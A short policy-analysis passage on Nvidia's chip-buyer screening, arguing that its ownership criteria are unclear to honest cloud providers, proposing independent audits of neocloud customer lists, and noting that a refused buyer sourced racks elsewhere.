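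Nvidia has a fair reason to keep some of its warning signs secret, since dishonest buyers could arrange their ownership to pass published criteria. But that doesn't justify leaving honest providers to guess what "Chinese company" means or how to calculate 51%. Nvidia does publish other rules for its partners. NVIDIA (2026) sets out detailed requirements for clouds that supply the company with computing capacity, and the company revised them three times between February and September.

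Outsiders also can't check the answers. A neocloud could leave a customer off its list, and Nvidia might not look hard for omissions because it makes money from each sale. An independent auditor could compare the lists with billing records and tell Nvidia only whether the neocloud had met the conditions. This would also keep customers' names from Nvidia, a potential competitor.

A buyer that Nvidia firmly refuses to supply may still get chips from other companies. Megaspeed, for example, ordered racks from Aivres after Nvidia stopped selling to it.
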